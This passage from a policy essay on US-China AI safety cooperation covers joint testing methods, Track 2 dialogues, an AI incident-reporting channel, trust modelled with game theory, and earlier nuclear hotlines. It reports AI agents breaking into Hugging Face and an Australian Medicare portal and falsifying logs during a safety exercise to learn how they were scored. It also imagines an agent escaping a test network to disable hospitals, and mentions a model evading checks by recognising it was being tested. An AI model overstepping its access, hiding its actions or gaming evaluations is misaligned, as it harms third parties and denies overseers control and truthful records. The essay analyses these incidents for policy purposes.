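The teams can test the method on a harmless task, such as growing and identifying an ordinary laboratory bacterium, using an open-weight model that both already have. If 10 of 40 beginners succeed with the internet alone, and 16 of another 40 succeed when they can also use the model, the measured uplift is 15 percentage points (from 25 to 40 per cent). But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about −5 to 35 points, so the teams could not tell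 whether the model helped at all. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 5 to 25 points, which would be decent evidence that it did.

A team that had been approving models based on 40-person trials would learn, without anyone describing a pathogen, that its trials could be missing a real danger. Each team would then use the better method on its own models with its own secret questions. In China, TC260 could write the larger sample size into a technical standard. CAISI could change its own tests, though it still could not hold back a model that failed them.

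The method has limits. The practice task may be a poor guide to the real one, since a beginner who can grow a harmless bacterium with a model's help may still be unable to make a weapon. Better testing methods could also help a state that secretly wanted a model for weapons work. The exchange would improve each side's tests, but neither team would find out how the other's models did, so Washington would not learn from it whether Chinese models are safe.

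### Whether testers need the other side's models

According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot meaningfully assess a system's safety without access to it. In Washington, which has already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, this argument can sound like a request for American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo calling Chinese access "politically radioactive", and they would leave it off the agenda.

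Most Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download them without asking permission. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites one such evaluation, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese testers cannot examine leading American models in the same way, because the companies keep the weights secret. According to aisafetychina's summary of his views, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges on evaluation to be reciprocal and says China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined.

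Whether testers need access to a model depends on what they want to know. The two teams in the example above could improve their methods without it. But if a Chinese official wants to check an American company's claim that a model is safe, someone on the Chinese side has to be able to test that model. The American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, but their countries are close allies. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing can expose both the model and the testers' systems to tampering. They also mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test questions private. Such environments would protect a Chinese team's questions, but an American company would still have to let the team use its model.

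The argument for access therefore holds for checking claims, but it does not justify delaying an exchange on methods. In the meantime, the United States could partly offset the imbalance by publishing more about how its models perform in safety tests, but CAISI has reportedly paused publication.

### What private experts have achieved

Researchers from the two countries kept working together while their governments were not talking. Bucknall and colleagues report that Americans have co-written more AI safety papers with researchers from China than from any other country since 2017, when China overtook Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

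Chinese and Western experts also meet in organised Track 2 talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and it led to a 2026 Brookings report on risks from non-state actors. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent Chinese and Western scientists. Participants issued joint statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Andrew Yao was among the Chinese scientists who signed their calls for red lines. In Venice, participants also identified verification methods as a subject for joint research.

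Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that connects safety researchers in China and the US, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The count isn't limited to talks with Americans, and it doesn't measure the dialogues' influence.

The evidence that these talks influenced governments is weaker. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for Geneva, but they do not identify anything that officials took from it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says that the scientists' joint statements informed later official negotiations. This is plausible, since some of the scientists also advise the Chinese government, but their influence is hard to separate from the other reasons governments had to discuss AI, including the technology's rapid progress.

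The creation of CnAISDA is better evidence, if Sheehan is right that Chinese experts took up the foreign advice and pushed their government to set up a body. The network still launched without China. CnAISDA's creation is an example of outside experts influencing a government's institutions, but not its policy on any particular risk.

There is less sign of influence in Washington. Asia Society says American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. Xiao adds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some may worry that taking part will make it harder to travel later. She recommends meeting online or in third countries.

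Track 2 participants may also be too hopeful about what governments will do. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from Track 2 or AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls, non-state actors and nuclear risk ranked highest on feasibility and value combined. The poll is tiny, and Kimmel found most of the participants through personal contacts, but it fits the view that biological misuse is a good place to start.

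Kimmel suggests an easy way to bring outside experts closer to the official talks. After the May summit, the US government asked for public comments on its new trade board with China. It could do the same for the AI dialogue, and ask companies and researchers which safety efforts would be less successful without the Chinese government's involvement.

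## The channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel serves a different purpose from the exchange on testing that Bessent described in the same speech. In that exchange, specialists can compare methods over many months, and postponing a meeting does little harm. The channel is for urgent reports of what an AI system has done, who is running it and whether they have stopped it. It works only if officials send warnings quickly, get the facts right, and use the channel even when the news embarrasses them.

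### How a warning would travel

A warning normally starts when someone at a company notices that a model has done something it should not have. The company tells its own government, whose officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad. If it is, they message a named contact in the other capital, who needs the authority to wake people up.

Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills on the subject, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, leading technology companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord sets no deadlines and does not require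 them to notify a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report breaches and hacks to the government, but it cannot make companies use them.

Some US states have gone further. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too long for another government trying to work out whether it is under attack, though it may suit a regulator studying patterns.

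Beijing has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that it splits oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of their article, adds that many of China's best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. The government has sent officials to AI labs to discuss holding back the most advanced models, so it can reach the companies when it wants to, but it still needs a routine way for them to report incidents.

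Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested mandatory incident reporting modeled on civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Aviation's international notification rule is also worth copying. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down notifies the countries that registered, designed and built it, so the first report comes from where people can see the damage rather than from the manufacturer.

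A first message about an AI incident could be short. It would state the time, the systems affected, whether the AI is still active, whether a government agency was directing it, what the recipient can do to block it, and when to expect an update. It would not need to explain how the model works. Follow-up matters because first reports are often wrong, and the other side will soon ignore a government that never corrects its mistakes. The two sides also need a rule on confidentiality. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

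### What the two governments have left open

Public statements do not define "incident" or specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash.

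Bessent's description of each side giving warnings about its own models is also ambiguous. If a criminal gang in a third country downloads an open-weight Chinese model and uses it to attack an American port, Beijing may know nothing about it. The country that can help most is usually the one where the operator or the servers are, because someone there can switch the system off. If the model is closed, its developer can often switch it off too.

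Analysts have suggested some of the missing details. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He thinks the line would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do major physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who also spoke to VOA, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

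The United States originally proposed alerts about AI incidents that count as threats to national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. She also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning against letting the dialogue drift "toward global governance". His position makes a joint monitoring body unlikely, but it should not rule out two duty officers, one in each country, who report incidents using an agreed form.

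### Two intrusions from the summer of 2026

Hugging Face is an American platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the platform was attacked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

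In the other case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

Suppose that both victims had been Chinese and that the channel had already existed. The table applies four thresholds to that scenario: the three above and a fourth adapted from a US-Soviet agreement of 1971. In it, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. That threshold depended on how the other side might react, so an AI version would cover any incident that the victim could reasonably mistake for a deliberate attack by the other state.

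| Threshold for a warning | Hugging Face case with a Chinese victim | Medicare case with a Chinese victim |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access | Yes, on 20 July at the earliest | Yes, in August at the earliest |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| Threat to national security | Arguable, since the victim is a private company | Probably, since the victim is a government system |
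| Victim could mistake it for a state attack | Yes, on 20 July at the earliest | Yes, in August at the earliest |

The harm threshold works worst in this case. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated programs break into a leading technology platform and cover their tracks, but Washington would not have had to explain because nothing important had broken. The national security threshold depends on who interprets it, and the government that has to admit the mistake is likely to interpret it more narrowly.

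Unauthorised access is a clearer test, but agents may enter systems without permission so often that nobody could treat each case as urgent. It is probably best to use the fourth threshold for immediate warnings and report the remaining intrusions in a regular written summary. To limit arguments about what a victim might reasonably think, the two sides could agree that any intrusion into a hospital, bank, power grid, government network or AI developer automatically meets the fourth threshold.

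Even the best threshold would not have produced a fast warning in either case, because a hotline between governments cannot make up for the days or weeks that pass before a company reports an incident. The dates in the table assume that OpenAI would have told Washington on the day it found out, which no federal law specifically required. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week before OpenAI identified its agents. Even the government of Australia, a close American ally, had to wait until the month after OpenAI learned of the intrusion.

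### A hospital network goes down

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

An American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on what it believes is a closed network. The agent escapes and disables the patient records and scanners of six hospitals in Hangzhou at 10 pm on a Saturday, 9 am in Washington. During the first hour, staff switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere. The hospitals' engineers suspect extortion, but no ransom demand arrives.

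By midnight the engineers have traced the intruder to servers rented from an American cloud company. A criminal gang, an American intelligence agency or a runaway agent could all have used those servers. The logs do not help much because the agent has altered them.

The report reaches Beijing at 1 am, three hours after the failure. Without a channel, security officials have to guess whether the hospitals are only the first targets. They may decide to cut network links with the United States or prepare to retaliate. American analysts who notice those preparations will not know what caused them.

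With a channel, Beijing sends a question at 1.15 am, and the American duty officer confirms receipt within minutes. The officer then has to find out whether any US agency is responsible and, if not, who rented the servers. The officer may not be cleared to know about secret operations and will need an answer from someone who is. The cloud company has to look up the customer on a Saturday afternoon, and reaches the AI company at 2.30 am Hangzhou time. Engineers there shut the agent down at 3 am.

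Fifteen minutes later, Washington replies that a private company's agent caused the failure by accident and that no US agency directed it. Washington also gives the time of the shutdown, the internet addresses the agent used and the software flaw it exploited, and promises another message at 6 am. By now both leaders have heard about the incident, as Sisson recommends for critical infrastructure.

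By 5 am the hospitals' engineers have confirmed that traffic from those addresses stopped at 3 am, and they have found the flaw and begun to fix it. They cannot confirm that the attack was an accident, but an attacker who wanted the hospitals out of action would be unlikely to explain how to get them running again. Beijing can therefore check what Washington did and infer something about what it intended, which partly answers LaRoche.

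The weak point in this timeline is the five hours it took to stop the agent. OpenAI needed about nine days from the start of the July attack to recognise that the agents were its own. The hypothetical company is faster because Beijing's question includes addresses that can be traced directly to it. Bessent described only warnings from the country whose model was involved. A channel limited to those would have carried nothing until the company knew its agent was responsible. The victim's government should therefore be able to use the line to ask questions and expect a prompt reply.

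### What happened to earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to transmit, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. They chose teleprinters over telephones so each side could write in its own language and translators would have time to get the meaning right. Operators sent test messages every hour.

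The leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards it only to investigate. Johnson was explaining a sudden move that his rival could have misread, which is close to what an AI channel would have to do. Soviet forces could check his explanation by watching where the planes went. Nobody can know whether Moscow would have misread the move without the message.

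The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The two governments banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, agreed on warning signals, and had their naval attachés exchange information about incidents. Naval officers also met every year to review incidents, and continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had badly damaged wider relations. Both navies could order their crews to comply, whereas the US government has much less control over private AI companies.

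American and Chinese officials have had less success reaching each other in crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries opened a hotline in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said it had rung for hours in an empty room when Americans used it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

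Routine military talks have also stopped when relations worsened. A 1998 agreement set up regular consultations on safety at sea and in the air. China suspended them in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

Military contacts have improved. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports a round of those consultations in November 2026 and a meeting earlier that month of a separate working group on crisis communication. But the two militaries have been slow to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes this to disagreement within the US administration, so Beijing is not the only source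 of delay.

China's silence in a crisis has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that officials cannot speak until the leadership has settled on a position. An AI channel could get around this by letting duty officers confirm receipt and pass on technical facts without accepting blame or stating a policy. The other is that Beijing withholds contact as a form of protest. No staffing arrangement can fix that, and Beijing could stop answering an AI line in a crisis over Taiwan, as it has with military lines. The line might be more likely to stay open if the two sides used it every month for minor matters, because both would then lose something they valued if it were cut off.

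### Reasons to stay silent, or to doubt a warning

A government that reports an incident admits a failure, and the details may also show a rival how good the model is at breaking into computers. That risk is a weaker reason not to report when the victim has already noticed the damage, because silence then hides very little.

The incentive to stay silent is much stronger when the victim has noticed nothing. Suppose an American AI agent enters a Chinese network through a flaw that the National Security Agency also uses for spying. A full warning would lead China to close the flaw, and the agency would lose its access, so it would have a strong reason to oppose the warning. Chinese intelligence services would have the same reason if the roles were reversed. The two governments could agree on a minimum message that gives the time, the target and whether the agent has stopped, but not how it got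 in. The victim would find this message less useful and harder to check, but would still know that it was probably not under attack.

Governments could also use the channel to deceive. One might pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, or invent an incident to extract details about a rival's models. The false excuse would be hard to keep using, because the attacker would have to stop the attack and help repair the damage each time, and a third "accident" of the same kind would convince nobody. An invented incident would reveal little if replies contained only times, addresses and fixes.

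Deception is most dangerous at the start of a war, when an attacker might value a few hours of confusion more than its reputation. So neither side should promise to hold back its defences while it waits for an answer. This limits what the channel can do in the worst case, but it also makes listening less risky for a government.

Finally, the recipient may not believe an honest warning. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. Beijing rejected the explanation, and President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for a week. The evidence for the American account was in American files and Chinese officials had little reason to accept it, so a faster telephone line would not have helped.

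An AI incident can be easier to explain because the victim's own network records hold some of the evidence, although an agent that falsifies logs may corrupt some of it. The two governments could also rehearse by regularly reporting minor incidents to each other that the recipient could check. Officials would then have some record of how accurate the channel's reports were before relying on it in an emergency.

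## What trust means between rivals, and what talks can show

If Washington's first ten incident reports proved accurate, Beijing would have good reason to believe the eleventh. But it would still know little about whether the United States would hold back a powerful new model if China did the same. People who hope that talks will lead to a treaty need the talks to build trust that each side will show restraint if the other does, which is more demanding than trust in each other's reports.

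### Trust as an estimate

Much of the theory comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. In a 2005 book he defined trust as the "belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation", as Wheeler (2008) quotes him. Mistrust is the belief that the other side would rather exploit one's cooperation. Such beliefs come in degrees, so *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) expresses trust, as Kydd defines it, as a probability. An American official might think there is a 50 per cent chance that China would rather return restraint than take advantage of it.

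A government deciding whether to hold back needs to know what its rival will do, so trust has to be an estimate of how the other side will act. Kydd defines trust in terms of what the other side wants, but China might sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still race because it expects the United States to.

Trust in this sense doesn't require goodwill. Beijing could dislike the United States and still trust it to hold back a model that both governments feared. Trust also differs from familiarity. Bessent and He Lifeng know each other from the trade talks, but each may have learned mainly that the other bargains hard. Predictability isn't enough either, because a rival that always races is predictable but nobody should trust it to stop.

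Wheeler, who studies trust between states, thinks Kydd misses an essential distinction, drawn by the philosopher Martin Hollis, between predicting what people will do and trusting them to do what is right. A partner that cooperates only out of self-interest will stop when its interests change. That is a fair warning, but neither Washington nor Beijing expects the other to act out of moral duty, so they can use only an estimate based on interests.

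### Four premises between talks and a treaty

The hope that talks could eventually lead to a treaty rests on four premises:

1. Talks reveal something about the other side's intentions.
2. What they reveal raises trust.
3. Higher trust makes restraint rational.
4. The two sides can then write that restraint into a binding agreement.

The argument fails if any one of them is false. It may also be circular, because Xiao thinks the official talks will themselves need a minimum of mutual confidence to make progress. A simple game shows how much trust each side would need before choosing restraint.

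### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose each country chooses either to restrain its most advanced AI development or to race, without knowing what the other has chosen. The invented numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each country, with the American result first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

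Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, and the worst for either is to hold back while the other races. Wheeler (2007) describes the same dilemma in general terms: a state can suffer severely if it trusts wrongly, but if it refuses to trust, it may end up in a competition that neither side wanted.

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China showing restraint. The United States' expected payoff is 4*p* if it shows restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it races. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be greater than two thirds.

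If China has a 50 per cent chance of holding back, restraint is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 2.5. An American president who believed these numbers would race, even if he would have preferred mutual restraint. In September, Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. A president who reasoned this way might say the same, but so might one who wanted to race regardless of what China did.

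### Why attending talks proves little

Suppose China is either willing to show restraint if it trusts the United States or unwilling to show restraint at all, and American officials think the two are equally likely. They invite China to a dialogue, and it accepts. If willing and unwilling governments are equally likely to accept, the officials have learned nothing from the acceptance and should still put the chance that China is willing at 50 per cent.

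Governments attend talks for many reasons, including trade, prestige and curiosity about a rival. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead over China gives him more leeway to approve the AI discussions, The Straits Times reports. If Chan is right, Beijing cannot treat Trump's approval as strong evidence that he is willing to slow down.

Promises made at the talks have the same problem when they are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing if they are false. In the game, a country that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races, so it has good reason to promise restraint. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on military AI is close to cheap talk. Bessent said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military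 Situations* (2026). Neither side has to show the other its weapons, and each can decide for itself which actions are major.

*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, a study in the British Journal of Political Science, shows in theory that a leader can reveal sincere intentions just by announcing them, if markets expect cooperation and make costly enough adjustments in response. If Trump announced a joint six-month pause in training, investors might immediately sell shares in American AI companies, and a president who secretly planned to race would suffer that loss for little gain. But investors would have almost no reason to react to an agreement to exchange views.

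Defenders of the first premise can reply that what people say in a meeting reveals things that their attendance alone does not. Sheehan makes the plausible point that a detailed conversation shows whether the other side has worked seriously on a problem. But this shows only effort on safety, and a country can work hard on safety while developing AI as fast as it can.

### What a costly step adds

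A costly signal is a step that a willing state is much more likely to take than an unwilling one, because the unwilling state would lose more by it. Even an expensive joint conference does not show which kind a state is if both kinds would happily pay for it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

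Suppose 80 per cent of willing governments would take a certain step, but only 20 per cent of unwilling ones would. Suppose also that American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China is willing. Out of 100 governments, half of them willing, 40 willing and 10 unwilling ones would take the step. If the officials see China take it, their estimate that China is willing rises to 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent.

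If a willing China then restrains itself, the United States gets 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. But a willing China also has to trust the Americans, and it may race out of caution if Washington has taken no comparable step. The overall chance of Chinese restraint stays above two thirds only if the chance that a willing China restrains itself is more than five in six. In practice, both governments would have to send a signal.

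The starting point matters as well. If American officials had begun with a belief of 20 per cent, the same step would have raised it only to 50, and they would have kept racing. They would have needed a second, independent step of equal strength to reach 80. To stop racing after only one step, they would have to start above one third.

### Why evidence can lower trust

The same calculation shows a weakness in the second premise. If China could have taken the step and did not, American belief falls to 20 per cent. Evidence that can raise trust must also be able to lower it, and before the Americans see what China does, the possible rise and fall, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. Talks therefore help a government find out whether trust is deserved, but they cannot be counted on to build it.

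That is still useful. If China is willing, American belief rises to 68 per cent on average in the example, and if China is unwilling, the Americans are better off knowing. The second premise is therefore reasonable for two willing governments, provided each can recognise the other's signals.

Offensive realists doubt this. They believe that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions. A hostile state will also take a safe step and wait for a better chance to exploit its rival, while a step risky enough to deter a hostile state may frighten off a peaceful one too. Kydd answers that, however little the two sides trust each other at first, there is always a level of risk that a peaceful state will accept and a hostile one won't, because only the hostile state gives up a chance of profitable exploitation when it cooperates. States that trust each other less have to start with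 smaller steps.

Yoder and Haynes tested this answer at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played games for money. In each game, the researchers paired two players at random and gave each the incentives of either a peaceful or a hostile state. Players knew their own type but only the odds that their partner was peaceful, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. They played one round, guessed their partner's type, and then played a second round. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much.

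The results partly support Kydd. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was a poor sign of good intentions. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 per cent of them, but they risked cooperating much less often. Pairs of peaceful players did best together when the first-round stakes were between these two levels, as Kydd's theory predicts.

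Even so, such pairs cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 per cent of the time at the best level of stakes, and 54 per cent when initial trust was also high. With low initial trust they failed 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Many players were so pessimistic that they earned less than they could have. In one high-trust version, cooperating in the first round earned 91 cents on average and refusing earned 65.

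Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may behave more rationally than students. But governments also have intelligence agencies, domestic opponents and decades of grievances, which could make them less rational. The percentages can't be applied to US-China relations. The experiment is decent evidence that costly signals work in the direction Kydd describes, but it also suggests that they may work much less well between governments that start out as suspicious as these two.

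### When racing pays more

So far we have assumed that a country would rather share restraint than get ahead alone. Suppose instead that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, perhaps because the winner gains a decisive economic or military lead. The other numbers stay the same.

Restraint is still worth 4*p*, but racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if American officials were certain that China would hold back, they would get 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. Chinese officials would have the same payoffs, so both countries would race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call the first game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan.

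The third premise is therefore false in the second game, and more talks of the same kind would not make it true. If a state completely trusted its rival to show restraint, it would only find it safer to exploit that rival.

The payoffs in the table would change if both governments came to believe that any race, even one they win, carries a serious risk of loss of control. Suppose this belief takes 2 off every outcome in which at least one country races. Racing alone is then worth 3, mutual racing 0, and holding back against a racer −2. Restraint is worth 6*p* − 2 and racing is worth 3*p*, so restraint is again the better choice when *p* exceeds two thirds. A government could also change the payoffs by agreeing to inspections that would catch a cheat before it gained much. Which game better describes the competition over AI depends on what each government believes it could win, and their beliefs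 may differ.

### From restraint to a binding text

Two governments may refuse to sign an agreement even if both have good reason to show restraint on AI. A US president might accept a six-month delay because he trusts Xi and can change his mind next month, but he may not want to bind his successors to limits on a technology that nobody can predict. A sceptic can also ask what an agreement adds if both sides already want to restrain themselves.

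In the stag hunt, a written agreement can help quite a lot. Two willing governments may both race because each expects the other to. An agreement that defines restraint and says when it starts gives each a reason to expect restraint from the other. Having it expire after a year or two would make it easier to sign. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement that doesn't change the payoffs does nothing, since each side still does better by breaking it. So the fourth premise is fairly safe if the third is true, at least for a narrow and temporary agreement, but an agreement cannot make up for the third premise being false.

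### Which steps on AI would be costly

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It cautions that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security.

**Admitting an incident.** A government's admission of an AI incident means most when the victim has noticed nothing, because the government could have kept quiet. If the US government gave Chinese officials such a warning, they would have reason to think it honest about accidents. They would learn less about whether it would slow AI development, because a government that intends to race also wants to avoid a war over a runaway agent. OpenAI's acknowledgment of its agents' intrusions this year is weak evidence about the American government because it came from a company.

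**Opening a test facility.** The United States could invite Chinese specialists to watch its testers at work, or China could invite Americans to Shanghai AI Lab. But a state with something to hide would readily show visitors one well-run laboratory and keep its most advanced work elsewhere. The visit would be more convincing if the guests could choose the site or the model at short notice, though even a willing host would then risk exposing secrets.

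A company that delays releasing a model loses customers and revenue. But it can keep using the model internally and training the next one, so a country that wants to win the race may not lose much. Chinese observers could read Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public as caution. But Anthropic still shared the model with selected organisations outside China, so they could also conclude that it was keeping an advantage among friendly organisations. Pausing training would be a much better signal than delaying a release, but it is harder for outsiders to see.

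**Binding one's own companies.** A government could pass a law that lets a regulator block dangerous models. A government that fears those models can take this form of parallel action before it trusts its rival, while one that mainly wants speed would see the law as a nuisance. Domestic regulation is therefore perhaps the most promising signal for governments that start with little trust, but it is also the one Washington has been least willing to send. After agreeing to the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). China's mandatory tests have mostly concerned political content, so Americans can reasonably doubt that the tests show China is willing to hold back on capability.

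*Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, argues that how much the adversary sacrifices does not fully explain which signals they believe. They also consider whether its leaders have risked their own political position by giving up some control over domestic politics. Trump could do this by fighting the American AI industry in Congress. It is hard to think of an equivalent for Xi, who faces no opposition party or hostile legislature. If the dissertation is right, American officials might dismiss a sincere Chinese step, even one that required a large sacrifice.

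Governments also send hostile signals, sometimes unintentionally. Xiao asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Her advice is sensible for keeping the talks going, but postponing sanctions for two weeks would be little evidence that a government is willing to cooperate, since an unwilling one could do the same just as easily.

### What talks can do without trust

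Two governments can benefit from talking even if neither changes its view of the other's intentions. Each may be certain that the other is racing and still want to prevent misunderstandings. Bessent said in November that the two sides should have "no illusions" about their differences, but he still wanted the dialogue for this purpose.

Technical talks can correct mistaken beliefs about the technology. For example, Chinese testers could explain how a model passed every check by recognising that it was being tested. If American engineers repeated the experiment on their own model and got the same result, they would not need to trust the Chinese testers. If US officials then concluded that a rushed model is more dangerous than they had thought, racing would become less attractive to them, even if their view of Chinese intentions had not changed.

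Beliefs about the other side's plans are harder to correct. Xiao notes that some people in Washington see China's new World AI Cooperation Organization as an answer to Pax Silica, the American-led technology supply-chain group. Chinese officials could explain what the organisation is for, but they would give a reassuring explanation whether or not it was true. She also says Beijing has not publicly set out its aims for the dialogue, which leaves others to guess. A written agenda would at least show the Americans what Beijing is asking for, though it would prove nothing about Chinese restraint.

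Talks can also produce shared terms. If officials agree in advance that an AI agent has escaped control when it continues after its operators order it to stop, they can discuss a real case without first arguing about what the term means. The definition would be just as useful to governments that distrust each other.

The simplest benefit is knowing whom to call. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and developing a more formal crisis mechanism later, because both governments are still building their expertise in AI safety. An American official could then ask a counterpart in Beijing about a strange intrusion the same night.

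## What earlier technical exchanges between rivals led to

American scientists have compared methods with counterparts from rival nuclear powers since the 1950s, and treaties followed some of these meetings. That doesn't prove the meetings caused the treaties, because leaders who have decided to cooperate may let their scientists talk before signing an agreement they would have signed anyway.

### The Geneva experts and the 1963 test ban

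By 1958, fallout from nuclear tests was alarming people in many countries, and in March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The superpowers disagreed about whether cheating on a test ban could be detected, so President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists study the question.

The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, describes one Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada facing four delegations from the Soviet bloc, though in effect the Soviet Union was negotiating with the West. The scientists worked out which instruments could detect the traces of a nuclear explosion, such as sound waves, radioactive debris and vibrations in the ground. They recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Eisenhower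 then offered to negotiate a suspension of tests based on their report, and stressed that the Soviet experts had agreed with it. Formal talks opened on 31 October.

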